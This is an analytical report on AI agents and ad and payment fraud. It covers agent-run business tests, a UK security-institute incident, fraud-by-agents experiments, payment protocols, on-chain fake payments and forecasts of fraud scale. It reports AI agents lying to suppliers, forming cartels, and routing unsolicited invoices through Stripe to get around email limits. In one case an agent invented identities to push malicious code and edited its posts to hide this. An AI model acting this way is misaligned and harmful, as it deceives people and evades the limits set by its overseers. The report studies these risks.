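The best evidence comes from how agents handled smaller obstacles during their tasks. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable 5.2 refused, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. An invented birth date may get past a web form, but a bank that asks for a passport and a live video of its owner is harder to deceive, and neither test included such a check.

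Accounts that don't handle money are easier to open. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, requires little more than an email address. In the British test described below, an agent created several false identities on GitHub and left behind accounts that later agents found and used.

This gap protects payment systems only against an agent working alone. A human fraudster can open the account himself, as Michael Smith did for his streaming royalties, and leave the rest to the agent.

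### What agents did to make money

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers about the prices it had been paying. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another, it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a can of soda when it was paying $1.35. It had asked for that discount but not received it. The new supplier matched the invented price.

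Bluffing about rival quotes is common among human buyers and isn't usually considered payment fraud. Withholding customers' refunds is closer to fraud. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May 2026, reports that earlier Claude models lied about paying refunds, but Opus 4.8 did not. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

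Conduct has not steadily improved or worsened from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Agents also cheated each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

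Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily an act could be detected than on how much harm it would do. If that is right, advertising is vulnerable, because fake views are hard to detect and each one does very little harm. But a single refusal to commit one crime is weak evidence for a general rule about what models will do.

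The closest case to payment fraud in these experiments involved real money. Qwen 3.8, one of Bottleneck Labs' seven models, offered paid inspections of people's computer code. After its email services cut it off for sending too much email, it used Stripe to deliver its messages instead, because Stripe emails every invoice to the customer. It sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599, totalling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. Its reasoning raised the possibility that this was too aggressive, but concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 got around its own email limit in the same way and sent another $81 in invoices.

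Bottleneck Labs stopped Qwen and cancelled the invoices after people complained about the spam emails. An advertiser who pays for fake views gets no such email to prompt a complaint.

Losses may make misconduct more likely. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small agent-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt. They found that financial pressure changed which tools the agents chose, and that the available options for relieving it were often harmful, such as dark-web activities. Because the researchers provided those tools, the experiment shows which tools agents will use when they are available, but not which they would seek out themselves.

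### Ten fraudsters among a hundred users

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) told the agents to deceive as many users as possible into sending money. The experiment therefore measures whether agents can commit fraud and obey instructions to do so, not whether they would decide to cheat on their own.

The experiment took place on a simulated social network with 10 malicious agents and 100 ordinary users, all played by AI. The malicious agents started with ready-made posts covering 28 kinds of fraud, from fake investments to fake charities. They could post, comment and send private messages, and they chose their own tactics. The researchers measured the share of users who lost money and the share of private conversations that ended in a payment.

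Fraudsters running DeepSeek-R1, the most successful model, defrauded 41 of the 100 users. When the researchers stopped them from privately sharing information and coordinating, they defrauded 17, and the share of conversations ending in payment fell from 60% to 35%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more persuasive in private, at 64%, but defrauded only 17 users. DeepSeek-R1 did better because its agents were so active in public. They wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 for GPT-4o, and this activity kept their posts near the top of other users' feeds. They also commented on one another's posts, simulating demand much as a botnet does with fake views, but to impress victims rather than to collect a fee per view.

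Ten fraudsters running another model, DeepSeek-V3, defrauded 12 of 100 users, 15 of 200 and 7 of 500, so the number of victims did not simply grow with the number of users. The capability of the model playing the victims mattered more. Most of the experiments used a fairly weak model, Qwen-2.5-32B, for that role. When DeepSeek-V3 played both the fraudsters and the victims, the fraudsters defrauded one user in 100.

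Small differences in these results mean little. Ren and colleagues report 11, 12 and 15 victims in different parts of their paper for what appears to be the same set-up with DeepSeek-V3. They call the rise in DeepSeek-V3's success in private chats from 45.8% to 50% after they added warnings a dangerous signal, but a change that small could easily be chance. The effect of collusion is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

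### Fake accounts in a British test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

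Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, but agents also deceived others in runs where the instructions were correct. The 10 runs are not fully independent, because one agent left public offers of cooperation and instructions that others picked up.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when they saw data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Methbot and 3ve went unnoticed for far longer. But the agent was running on AISI's own computers, where its traffic looked odd, and even there AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran.

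### When no agent checks the whole

A team of agents could also commit fraud without any one of them intending to. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to miss more cases or exceed the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 a patient.

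Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

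A second task was to recommend news articles, and the most-read articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points on this task, the smallest of the five, and diffusion of responsibility explained the results less well. A model's behavior in one team is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another.

No agent in this study committed fraud. But if a company tells a team of agents to raise its website's advertising revenue, one agent might buy visitors, another place the ads and a third report the income, and none may be responsible for checking whether the visitors are human. The most reliable remedy in the study was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager define "safe" in writing. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

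### Would they do it outside a test?

Agents may cheat in simulations because they know that nobody gets hurt. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. This possibility weakens the vending machine results considerably, but it doesn't explain Qwen's invoices, which went to real people through a real payment company.

A real maintainer had to spot and reject the agent's malicious code, whether or not the agent knew it was acting in the real world. AISI could not say when, or how far, the agent understood this, and its first analysis gave mixed results. AISI also could not say how likely such behaviour is in other settings or outside tests.

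Another objection is that the instructions invite misconduct. Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent that only its bank balance counts, and a person who took that literally might cheat too. That may be true, but owners who want money will give their agents similar instructions. The objection is a better reason not to treat the results as a general rate of dishonesty, because they show only how often a few models cheated under one kind of instruction, usually in a dozen runs or fewer.

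The reported misconduct was much milder in Andon Labs' December test, which had rules against spamming and obstructing refunds. It included Neon promising customers things it did not yet have and the two false birth dates. The rules may partly explain the difference, but the models were also newer than those Bottleneck Labs used, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### What refusals and monitoring stop

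A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter its output, close the accounts of customers who misuse it, and train it to refuse harmful requests. AISI ran its test with the filters against cyberattacks switched off, whereas the public gets these models with the filters on.

In Ren and colleagues' experiment, only Llama-3.1-405B often refused to act. The next most reluctant model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused just 0.3% of the time, although its instructions were openly fraudulent. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and Fable's refusals suggest that some newer models are stricter. Ad fraud is harder to prevent through refusals because most of its steps, such as writing an article, opening a web page or watching a video, are things that honest customers also ask agents to do. Hollbeck and colleagues also tested a form of this problem by measuring how readily browser agents complete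 a purchase when the page hides its illegal context.

An AI monitor can examine many actions together. Ren and colleagues had one read the public activity on their simulated network and ban suspicious accounts. It caught about three quarters of the malicious agents running DeepSeek-V3, banned no ordinary users, and cut victims from 15 to 3. The fraudsters made up one in eleven accounts and posted obvious scams, so fraud would be harder to catch on a real platform.

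A provider's safeguards don't stop a fraudster who downloads a model and runs it on his own computers. No provider sees his requests or can close his account, and he can alter the model so that it stops refusing. Hollbeck and colleagues included two models altered in this way when they repeated their tests in December 2026. He gives up little in ability, since Andon Labs puts Chinese models, many of them downloadable, about 111 days behind Western ones at running the vending machine. Other companies can still block him. The email services that blocked Qwen acted because of how much email it sent, and they would have done the same whoever was running the model.

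## Payment systems: where they resemble advertising and where they do not

The strangers who received Qwen's invoices could ignore them, but a cardholder whose number has been stolen has to notice the charge and get the money back. An advertiser receives a bill that doesn't show that the viewers were machines.

### From the buyer's card to the merchant's account

A card payment involves at least five parties: the cardholder, the merchant, the bank that issued the card, the merchant's bank, and a card network such as Visa that connects the two banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes these parties in a study of how shops selling counterfeit goods get paid.

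Suppose someone buys a $100 pair of shoes online. The shop sends the card number and the price to its bank, which asks the bank that issued the card to approve the purchase. The issuing bank checks details such as the amount, the country and the type of shop. If it approves, it sets the $100 aside. The transfer between the banks, called settlement, happens later in a batch. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), a study of online markets built for AI agents, says card settlement commonly takes one to three business days.

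The cardholder can dispute the charge many months later. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant has to return the money and pay a fee. If the merchant has disappeared, its bank bears the loss.

Banks therefore assess merchants before opening accounts, and charge risky ones more. An ordinary shop might pay under 2% of each sale, and an online pharmacy 10% or more. Banks that accept risky merchants also commonly hold back 10% of the merchants' revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a merchant who turns out to be a criminal can lose all the money held back.

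| | Card payment | Advertising payout |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer pays for | Goods or a service the buyer expects to receive | The attention of people the buyer never meets |
| Who can spot a fake | The cardholder, from one line on a statement | Somebody who compares many visits |
| How the buyer gets money back | Chargeback, for months after paying | Mostly by refusing to pay the invoice |
| When the seller gets the money | Usually within days | Often after 60 days or more |
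| Who checks the seller | A bank that may have to cover the seller's chargebacks | A platform or reseller that earns more when the seller does |

The most important difference is that cardholders get a statement on which they can spot charges they didn't make. If a thief takes $10 from each of 10,000 cards and only 2% of the cardholders notice and complain, the banks still receive 200 complaints about the same merchant. A fraudster who makes the same $100,000 by selling fake ad views at a cent each must fake ten million views, but the advertisers who paid for them can't point to the particular views they didn't receive.

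Slow payment does give advertisers one advantage, since a card thief may have emptied his merchant account before the first statements arrive.

Criminals can also get around the bank's checks much as they get around an advertising platform's. McCoy and colleagues describe companies that register many shell businesses, open merchant accounts for them, and pass other people's sales through those accounts. The resellers in the ZeroAccess study hid the source of clicks in a similar way. But reselling ad slots is normal in advertising, while passing off one merchant's sales as another's breaks the card networks' rules, so a bank can close the account as soon as it finds out.

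### Frauds that need stolen money, and frauds that need a reward

Several kinds of payment fraud involve a fake merchant or a fake customer. They differ in whose money the fraudster takes, which largely determines who will notice.

| Fraud | Where the money comes from | Who is best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fake merchant charging stolen cards | Cardholders, then the banks | Cardholders |
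| Card testing (small purchases to find out which stolen numbers work) | Cardholders, in later purchases | Merchants and banks that see many small or failed payments |
| Refund abuse (claiming money back for goods kept or never bought) | The merchant | The merchant, by comparing refunds with returned goods |
| Sham sales between accounts that one party controls | Whoever rewards the seller for making sales | Whoever pays the reward |

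Some fake merchants charge willing customers for worthless products, as did sellers of fake antivirus software (ZeroAccess's first business). McCoy and colleagues cite research showing that these sellers adjusted their refunds to keep chargebacks below the level at which banks act. The banks were counting complaints, so the sellers could avoid action by refunding enough of the customers who were likely to complain.

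Sham sales are the closest equivalent to fake ad views, and nobody complains about them because the buyer and the seller are the same person. On its own, a sham sale loses money. Stripe's standard American price for an online card payment is 2.9% plus 30 cents, so somebody who buys $100 of goods from himself gets $96.80 back. He profits only if the sale earns him more than $3.20 from someone else, perhaps through a cashback offer, a subsidy for new merchants, or a loan that depends on his turnover. Michael Smith's streaming fraud worked this way, in that he paid for subscriptions and collected royalties.

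People may fake trades even when nobody pays them to, because lively trading can attract real traders to a market. *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025) reports that Columbia University researchers found significant wash trading on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. In wash trading, users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts, which adds to the volume without changing what anybody owns.

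A bank that looks for stolen cards won't find sham sales, because the cards are genuine. The organisation paying the reward can protect itself by keeping the reward smaller than the cost of a sham sale, or by delaying payment until it has checked whether the buyers are connected to the seller.

### What proves that a person approved an agent's purchase

Banks have had decades to learn how stolen cards get used, but a legitimate AI agent can look like a fraudster because it is also a machine using somebody else's card. The card networks and several technology companies have introduced systems that let shops distinguish such agents from fraudsters.

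Under its Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa vets each agent and then issues it a secret signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent uses the key to sign its requests to a shop, and the shop checks the signature against a public key. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says this shows that the request is authentic and unaltered.

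The signature identifies the agent, but a trusted agent could still buy something its owner never asked for. Visa therefore replaces the card number with a token that only one agent can use, and the owner can approve with a fingerprint or face scan, as Visa's *Security and Trust* explains. Visa also records the limits on what the agent may do, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar*.

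Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses tokens in place of the customer's card. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Verifiable Intent combines the customer's identity, the instructions and the result in one tamper-resistant record that everyone involved can check in a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. If someone asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys $140 boots, the record should settle the dispute. Eco, a company that sells payment technology, says that customers keep their chargeback rights and that the issuing bank bears fraud losses, as it does for other Mastercard tokens.

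*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, briefly describes two other systems. Google's AP2 is a framework for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchase. ACP, a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy things while talking to an AI assistant, so they are there to approve the purchase.

All four systems address theft and misunderstanding. They do little against sham sales, because the person who controls both the agent and the shop did authorise the purchase and would have perfect records of it.

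Few people use these systems yet. In October 2026 Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). But Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026) reported the next day that agents were still making few purchases on Visa's network. That is too little use to show how well the safeguards work against people trying to defeat them.

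### x402: payment without a bank

Cards are badly suited to very small purchases because an agent buying a one-cent weather forecast would also have to pay a 30-cent fee. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released in May 2025, avoids the card fee by using stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency. Nearly all x402 payments use USDC, which is worth a dollar.

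The agent requests something from a website, and the site responds with a price. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount from its wallet and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the transfer to a blockchain (a ledger that anyone can read), and pays the transaction fee.

The signature proves that whoever holds the wallet's key agreed to the transfer, but not who that is or whether a person knew about the purchase. Hodge points out that nobody reviews the payment between the agent's signature and the transfer, so a bank has no chance to hold it or ask for confirmation. Controls designed around human shoppers also don't suit these payments, which are too small to exceed a limit on amounts and so numerous that a limit on their number would flag nearly all of them, including legitimate ones.

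The buyer also has no equivalent of a chargeback. Owners can limit the damage in advance. For example, Amazon's cloud service lets them set budget and time limits on agents' payments, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). The agent still has to trust the facilitator, whose work it can't verify. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes weaknesses at every stage, from finding a seller to receiving what the agent paid for.

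When an agent buys thousands of answers at a fraction of a cent each, its owner is in much the same position as an advertiser. The owner may get a complete list of payments, but each payment is too small for anyone to check whether the answer was worth having or whether the seller was genuine.

### Measuring fake customers on a public ledger

Outsiders can see every x402 payment on the ledger, which they could never do with payments between advertising resellers. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported in October that the analysis company Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million payments on Base, the blockchain that carries much of this traffic.

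*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million and averaged about 32 cents each.

The usual signs of a bot were little help in finding fake customers, because a genuine AI agent is a bot too. It may work around the clock and pay the same tiny amount thousands of times. A company may also fund all its customers' agents from one wallet, as a fraudster would with fake customers. Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money ever reached anybody outside a group of linked wallets. They linked wallets mainly when their first money had come from the same unusual source.

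| Type of payment | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious (a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group) | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal (between linked wallets, in a group that some money does leave) | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| All others | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest linked group, wallets sent 31.6 million payments, worth $415,765, to a single recipient. More than 98% of the money then went back to the wallet that had funded the senders. The group did not recover the other $6,917, or about one dollar for every 4,500 payments.

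The amount that genuine customers spent is much less certain. It was at most $20.3 million, the total without the fictitious payments, but only $187,861 demonstrably went from apparently unconnected buyers to a service listed in the main catalogue of x402 sellers. The higher figure includes internal payments, some of which may be a company's bookkeeping for real customers, and the lower one leaves out any genuine sellers outside the catalogue. The ledger can't narrow the range because it doesn't record whether anyone received a service.

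Other analysts have used different rules and periods:

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| Artemis, via Four Pillars | 64% of payments artificial on average from November 2025 to February 2026, with a peak of 90% in one day |
| Artemis, via Four Pillars, roughly 250 days after x402's release | Artificial share in the 20% range, down from around 90% early on |
| Artemis, via Vaughn | About half of payments artificial |
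| Visa and Artemis, via The Defiant | $19 million of spending after adjustment, about 90% of it from some 4,000 wallets |
| Hodge | $25.6 million left of $52.7 million after screening, of which 0.6% to 7.5% looked like agents' spending |

The crypto research firm Four Pillars, the journalist Vaughn and The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reported figures from the data company Artemis. Artemis keeps its detailed rules secret so that nobody can design payments to evade them, but this also prevents anyone from checking its results. The fall to the 20% range that Four Pillars reported came after the largest group of self-paying wallets had stopped.

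The estimates of value agree more closely than the estimates of the artificial share. Three analyses that exclude suspicious payments put the total at about $19 million, at most $20 million and $26 million, though they don't cover identical periods or blockchains. Most of that money may have nothing to do with AI. Hodge's percentages imply that agents spent between about $150,000 and $1.9 million, and ordinary scripts could have made the other payments. Hodge assumes that a real agent pays varying prices, so his test would reject an honest agent that uses one service at a fixed price.

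None of this proves fraud. Ling and colleagues make no claim about why anyone made the payments, and moving your own money in a circle isn't theft. But people had reasons to inflate the number of payments. Public indexes rank services by it, and some cryptocurrency projects cite transaction volume to promote their tokens. Anyone who bought a token because of that volume would have been misled about how many real customers there were.

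Faking these customers was also nearly free, because the facilitators paid all the transaction fees. Ling and colleagues put the fees at about $356,000 for 136.7 million payments, or a quarter of a cent each. With a 30-cent card fee, the same payments would have cost $41 million in fees, almost as much as the total amount transferred. When the largest facilitator started charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, daily volume fell by roughly 680,000 payments, its largest sustained drop. The fee may not explain the whole drop, because some of the large groups were winding down that month anyway.

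The timing of payments also helped to separate the groups. Ling and colleagues measured how much each payer's activity varied over the day, with 0 meaning equal activity at every hour. The median was 0.79 for payers who used advertised services and 0.08 for those making fictitious payments. The first group presumably worked mostly when people were awake to give instructions. A fraudster could copy that daily pattern, as Methbot's programmers copied mouse movements, but had little reason to do so while only the number of payments mattered.

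### Closing the sellers' bank accounts

Criminals can replace a website in minutes, but replacing a bank account takes much longer. In a 2011 study, McCoy and colleagues found that three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods they examined. They suggested that cutting sellers off from their banks might work better than blocking their emails or websites.

The 2012 study tested this. Over two years, the researchers attempted 676 orders with 40 networks of shops selling medicines or counterfeit software, and 429 went through. Each successful order revealed which bank handled the payment. Meanwhile, companies whose brands the shops were using made their own test purchases and complained to the card networks. The researchers could then compare merchant accounts that had gone out of use after drawing a complaint with those that had gone out of use without one.

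| What happened at the next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| The network used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| The network used a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

All but a few of the accounts that drew complaints disappeared within 30 days. But the complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks, and the share that stopped selling was hardly higher than without a complaint. For medicines, it was slightly lower, at 13% with a complaint and 18% without. For software, it was 38% against 18%, but only 16 software accounts drew complaints, so the difference could be chance.

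The researchers had better evidence about software from the sellers themselves. One large manufacturer had targeted every network that sold counterfeit software and complained about each new account they opened, so a bank that accepted them could expect trouble immediately. One network told its affiliates that it was closing while it looked for another bank. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all of the networks had closed, but two kept their banks by no longer selling the manufacturer's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand.

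Being forced to change banks was expensive even for sellers who stayed in business. The move could take weeks, and the old bank often kept more than $1 million in held-back revenue. Some medicine sellers tried to keep out test buyers by asking customers for identity documents, but one affiliate said that only about 10% of his orders were then completed. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and they could lose the account for that even if no brand owner complained.

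Payment companies have had similar results with "booters", websites that charge to knock other websites offline. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) followed 60 of them that accepted PayPal. After the researchers reported the booters' accounts, PayPal investigated and suspended the accounts, which disrupted payments for most of the 60. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), PayPal closed more accounts in 2017, and the booters' revenue dropped significantly before the booters switched to cryptocurrency. According to the same study, actions against booters often had short-lived effects, partly because customers moved to other booters.

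### When the money arrives at once

Account closures hurt these sellers because few banks would accept them, a new account took weeks to open, and the old bank was still holding some of their money. But a seller who takes stablecoins can create a new wallet in seconds, needs no bank's approval, and owns the money as soon as it arrives.

In 2012, some counterfeit software sellers who had lost their card accounts tried PayPal and Bitcoin without success. McCoy and colleagues thought the success of such alternatives depended on how familiar customers were with them. Unfamiliarity is no longer an obstacle if the customer is an AI agent with a wallet, or a fake customer controlled by the seller.

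The speed of payment matters whatever the currency. Suppose a fraud brings in $10,000 a day and somebody stops the payments after 30 days.

| Terms of payment | Already paid out | Can still be withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, paid after 60 days | $0 | $300,000 |
| High-risk card account, paid after 2 days with 10% held back | $252,000 | $48,000 |
| Instant payout | $300,000 | $0 |

Cardholders could recover more than the $48,000 through chargebacks, partly at the expense of the merchant's bank. With instant payouts, the only defence is to refuse the payment, so a filter has to recognise the fraud before the money is sent. An advertising network that started paying publishers daily would no longer have months of click records to help it catch patient fraudsters before paying them, unless it held back part of the money as banks do.

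Stablecoins still leave some points where somebody could intervene. One facilitator handled 63.5% of the x402 payments on Base, and the fall in January suggests that its decisions can affect the whole system. However, Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators, so a seller refused by one can try another. The issuer of USDC, which can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet, would be harder to avoid because 99.6% of the money in Hodge's data was in USDC.

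Most fraudsters also eventually want to convert their cryptocurrency into money they can spend elsewhere, and the exchanges that do this usually ask for identification. The three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times had received their first funds from two large exchanges, Binance and Gate, which may know who owned the wallets even though the ledger shows only their addresses.

Advertising fraudsters can't switch to stablecoins when a platform closes their accounts, because they have to accept whatever form of payment the platform offers. An account in a plausible name would be as hard for them to replace as a merchant account was for the counterfeit software sellers if advertising companies checked new publishers as carefully as banks check risky merchants. Google's closure of thousands of BADBOX 2.0 publisher accounts suggests that advertising companies are less careful.

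## Forecasting the scale of fraud run by AI agents

Nobody has measured how much AI agents take from advertisers, so any estimate has to start from older frauds and forecasts. The forecasts have a poor record. In one of the best known, the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body for large brands, warned in June 2016 that ad fraud would probably exceed $50 billion a year by 2025, which would make it organised crime's largest source of income after drugs (WFA, 2016).

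### Ten per cent of a growing market

Kotila, Cuevas Rumin and Dhar (2016) explain the figure in *Compendium of ad fraud knowledge for media investors*. They expected the digital advertising market to grow from $150 billion in 2016 to as much as $500 billion in 2025, and assumed that fraud would take a constant share. A share of 10% gives $50 billion, which they thought conservative, and 30% gives about $150 billion. The studies they cited put advertisers' exposure to fraud at between 2% and 90%, so the same method could have produced any figure from $8 billion to $450 billion.

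We have no agreed total for 2025 to compare with the forecast, but the assumption of a constant share soon looked doubtful. ANA (2019) expected bots to cost advertisers $5.8 billion that year, down from $6.5 billion in its 2017 study, even though spending on digital ads had grown by 25.4%. Those figures imply that the bots' share of spending fell by nearly 30% in two years.

Other organisations published much larger totals. The Drum's *Ad fraud may cost industry $16.4bn in 2017 says study* (2017) reported estimates from Adloox, a fraud detection company. The market research firm Juniper Research published its own in 2019.

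| Year | ANA | Rival estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | just over $7 billion | $12.5 billion (Adloox) |
| 2017 | $6.5 billion | $16.4 billion (Adloox) |
| 2019 | $5.8 billion | $42 billion (Juniper Research) |

In 2019 Juniper Research also forecast losses of $100 billion by 2023. Juniper's *Quantifying the cost of ad fraud* (2023) put that year's losses at about $84 billion and called the forecast very close, but both figures are the firm's own estimates. The report also promotes Fraud Blocker, a company that sells protection against fake clicks. The report's figure of 37 billion fraudulent clicks in 2023 implies a cost to advertisers of $2.27 per click, if clicks made up the whole loss. ZeroAccess's clicks cost 10 to 30 cents in 2013, and at that price 37 billion clicks would cost $4 billion to $11 billion. Clicks may have become more expensive since, and the loss may include ads sold by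 the view, which would explain part of the gap.

The totals also differ because people count different things. According to WARC, a marketing research service, attempts at fraud made up 20% to 35% of ad impressions in the ANA study, but filters and refunds kept most of them from costing advertisers money. Without those defences, losses would have reached $14 billion a year. White Ops and the ANA's *Bot Baseline 2018-2019* drew on 50 companies and measured only bots, so it leaves out frauds that exploit real customers, like the one Uber alleged. It also misses any bots that White Ops failed to recognise. Estimates of the market's size differed too, with Adloox putting worldwide digital spending in 2016 at $66 billion, less than half of Kotila and colleagues' figure.

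Known frauds provide a rough check on these figures. The branch of 3ve with financial records may have cost advertisers about $35 million a year. About 1,400 frauds of that size would have to run at once to cost advertisers $50 billion a year, and about 165 to reach ANA's $5.8 billion.

### ZeroAccess on paper

In *Business Model of a Botnet*, Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis (2018) estimated what botnet owners spend and earn. Their example of click fraud is ZeroAccess, a botnet of 140,000 infected computers.

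| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Malicious software | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Infecting 140,000 computers, at 9.35 cents each | $13,090 |
| Hosting | under $70 |
| Fees for moving the money, at 3% | $750,000 a month |
| Revenue | up to $25 million a month |

The revenue figure comes from Kindsight's estimate that advertisers might lose $900,000 a day, not from what the operators received. Pearce and colleagues' lower estimate of those losses is $3 million a month. If the operators received 7% of that, the share an industry executive suggested to Chen and colleagues, they made $210,000 a month, less than a hundredth of $25 million.

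The number of computers doesn't fit either. If advertisers lost $900,000 a day to 140,000 computers, they would lose $6.43 per computer, whereas 3ve earned about 8 cents a day from each of its computers. Kindsight's estimate was for about a million computers.

Putman and colleagues also concluded that starting a botnet costs very little compared with what it earns, and this conclusion is more reliable. If revenue were $210,000 a month, the software, infections and hosting would cost about 11% of the first month's income. The fraud would still be profitable, although these costs leave out the programmers' wages.

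### A model built from proven cases

A simple model of the money that fraudsters keep is:

total take = number of operations × daily paid income × days until stopped − costs

Income has to be "paid" because bid requests and blocked views earn nothing. Four cases have figures from courts or prosecutors:

| Operation | Received per day | Days covered | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Smith's streaming fraud | $3,200 | about 2,550 | $8.1 million |
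| Methbot | $7,800 | about 820 | at least $6.4 million |
| DNSChanger | about $9,000 | about 1,600 | $14 million |
| 3ve, one branch | $56,000 | 517 | $29 million |

A fairly typical operation in this group receives $10,000 a day for 900 days, or $9 million in total. It is probably much larger than a typical fraud, because prosecutors choose large cases.

Costs are poorly documented, so the calculations below assume that before AI they were 30% of income. The calculations start with ten operations, an arbitrary number, because nobody knows how many are running. Together, the ten would receive $90 million and keep $63 million after costs.

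### What cheap labour changes

AI makes content cheaper to produce and software cheaper to maintain. Putman and colleagues valued software maintenance at $59 per hour of a programmer's time. One person can therefore run more frauds at once, like the man who did only 11% of the work of running his botnet.

However, AI labour doesn't increase advertisers' budgets. It also doesn't supply a payout account in a plausible name or a way to turn the balance into money the fraudster can spend.

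Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied how criminals were using AI by reading underground forums. They collected almost 98,000 discussions related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025, and later added data up to July 2026. Forum members used AI mainly in schemes that already earned very little per unit, such as mass-produced blogs that carry ads. They found almost no discussion of agents handling the logistics of cybercrime, and no market for AI services that cash out the proceeds.

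These forums are open to anyone, so they provide little evidence about closed groups, and someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret. But Hughes and colleagues argue that if such tools worked well, people would be selling them or writing guides to them, as they did with earlier tools.

### Lower costs, or more frauds

The table applies the model to two ways AI could change ad fraud. In the first, AI cuts costs from 30% of income to 10% and changes nothing else. In the second, 5,000 small frauds replace the ten large ones. Each small fraud receives $40 a day, or $280 a week, in line with the few hundred dollars a week that Hughes and colleagues report for small AI-assisted schemes such as selling eBooks.

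| Scenario | Operations | Income per day, each | Days | Total income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | $10,000 | 900 | $90 million | $63 million |
| AI lowers costs only | 10 | $10,000 | 900 | $90 million | $81 million |
| Many small frauds | 5,000 | $40 | 900 | $180 million | $162 million |
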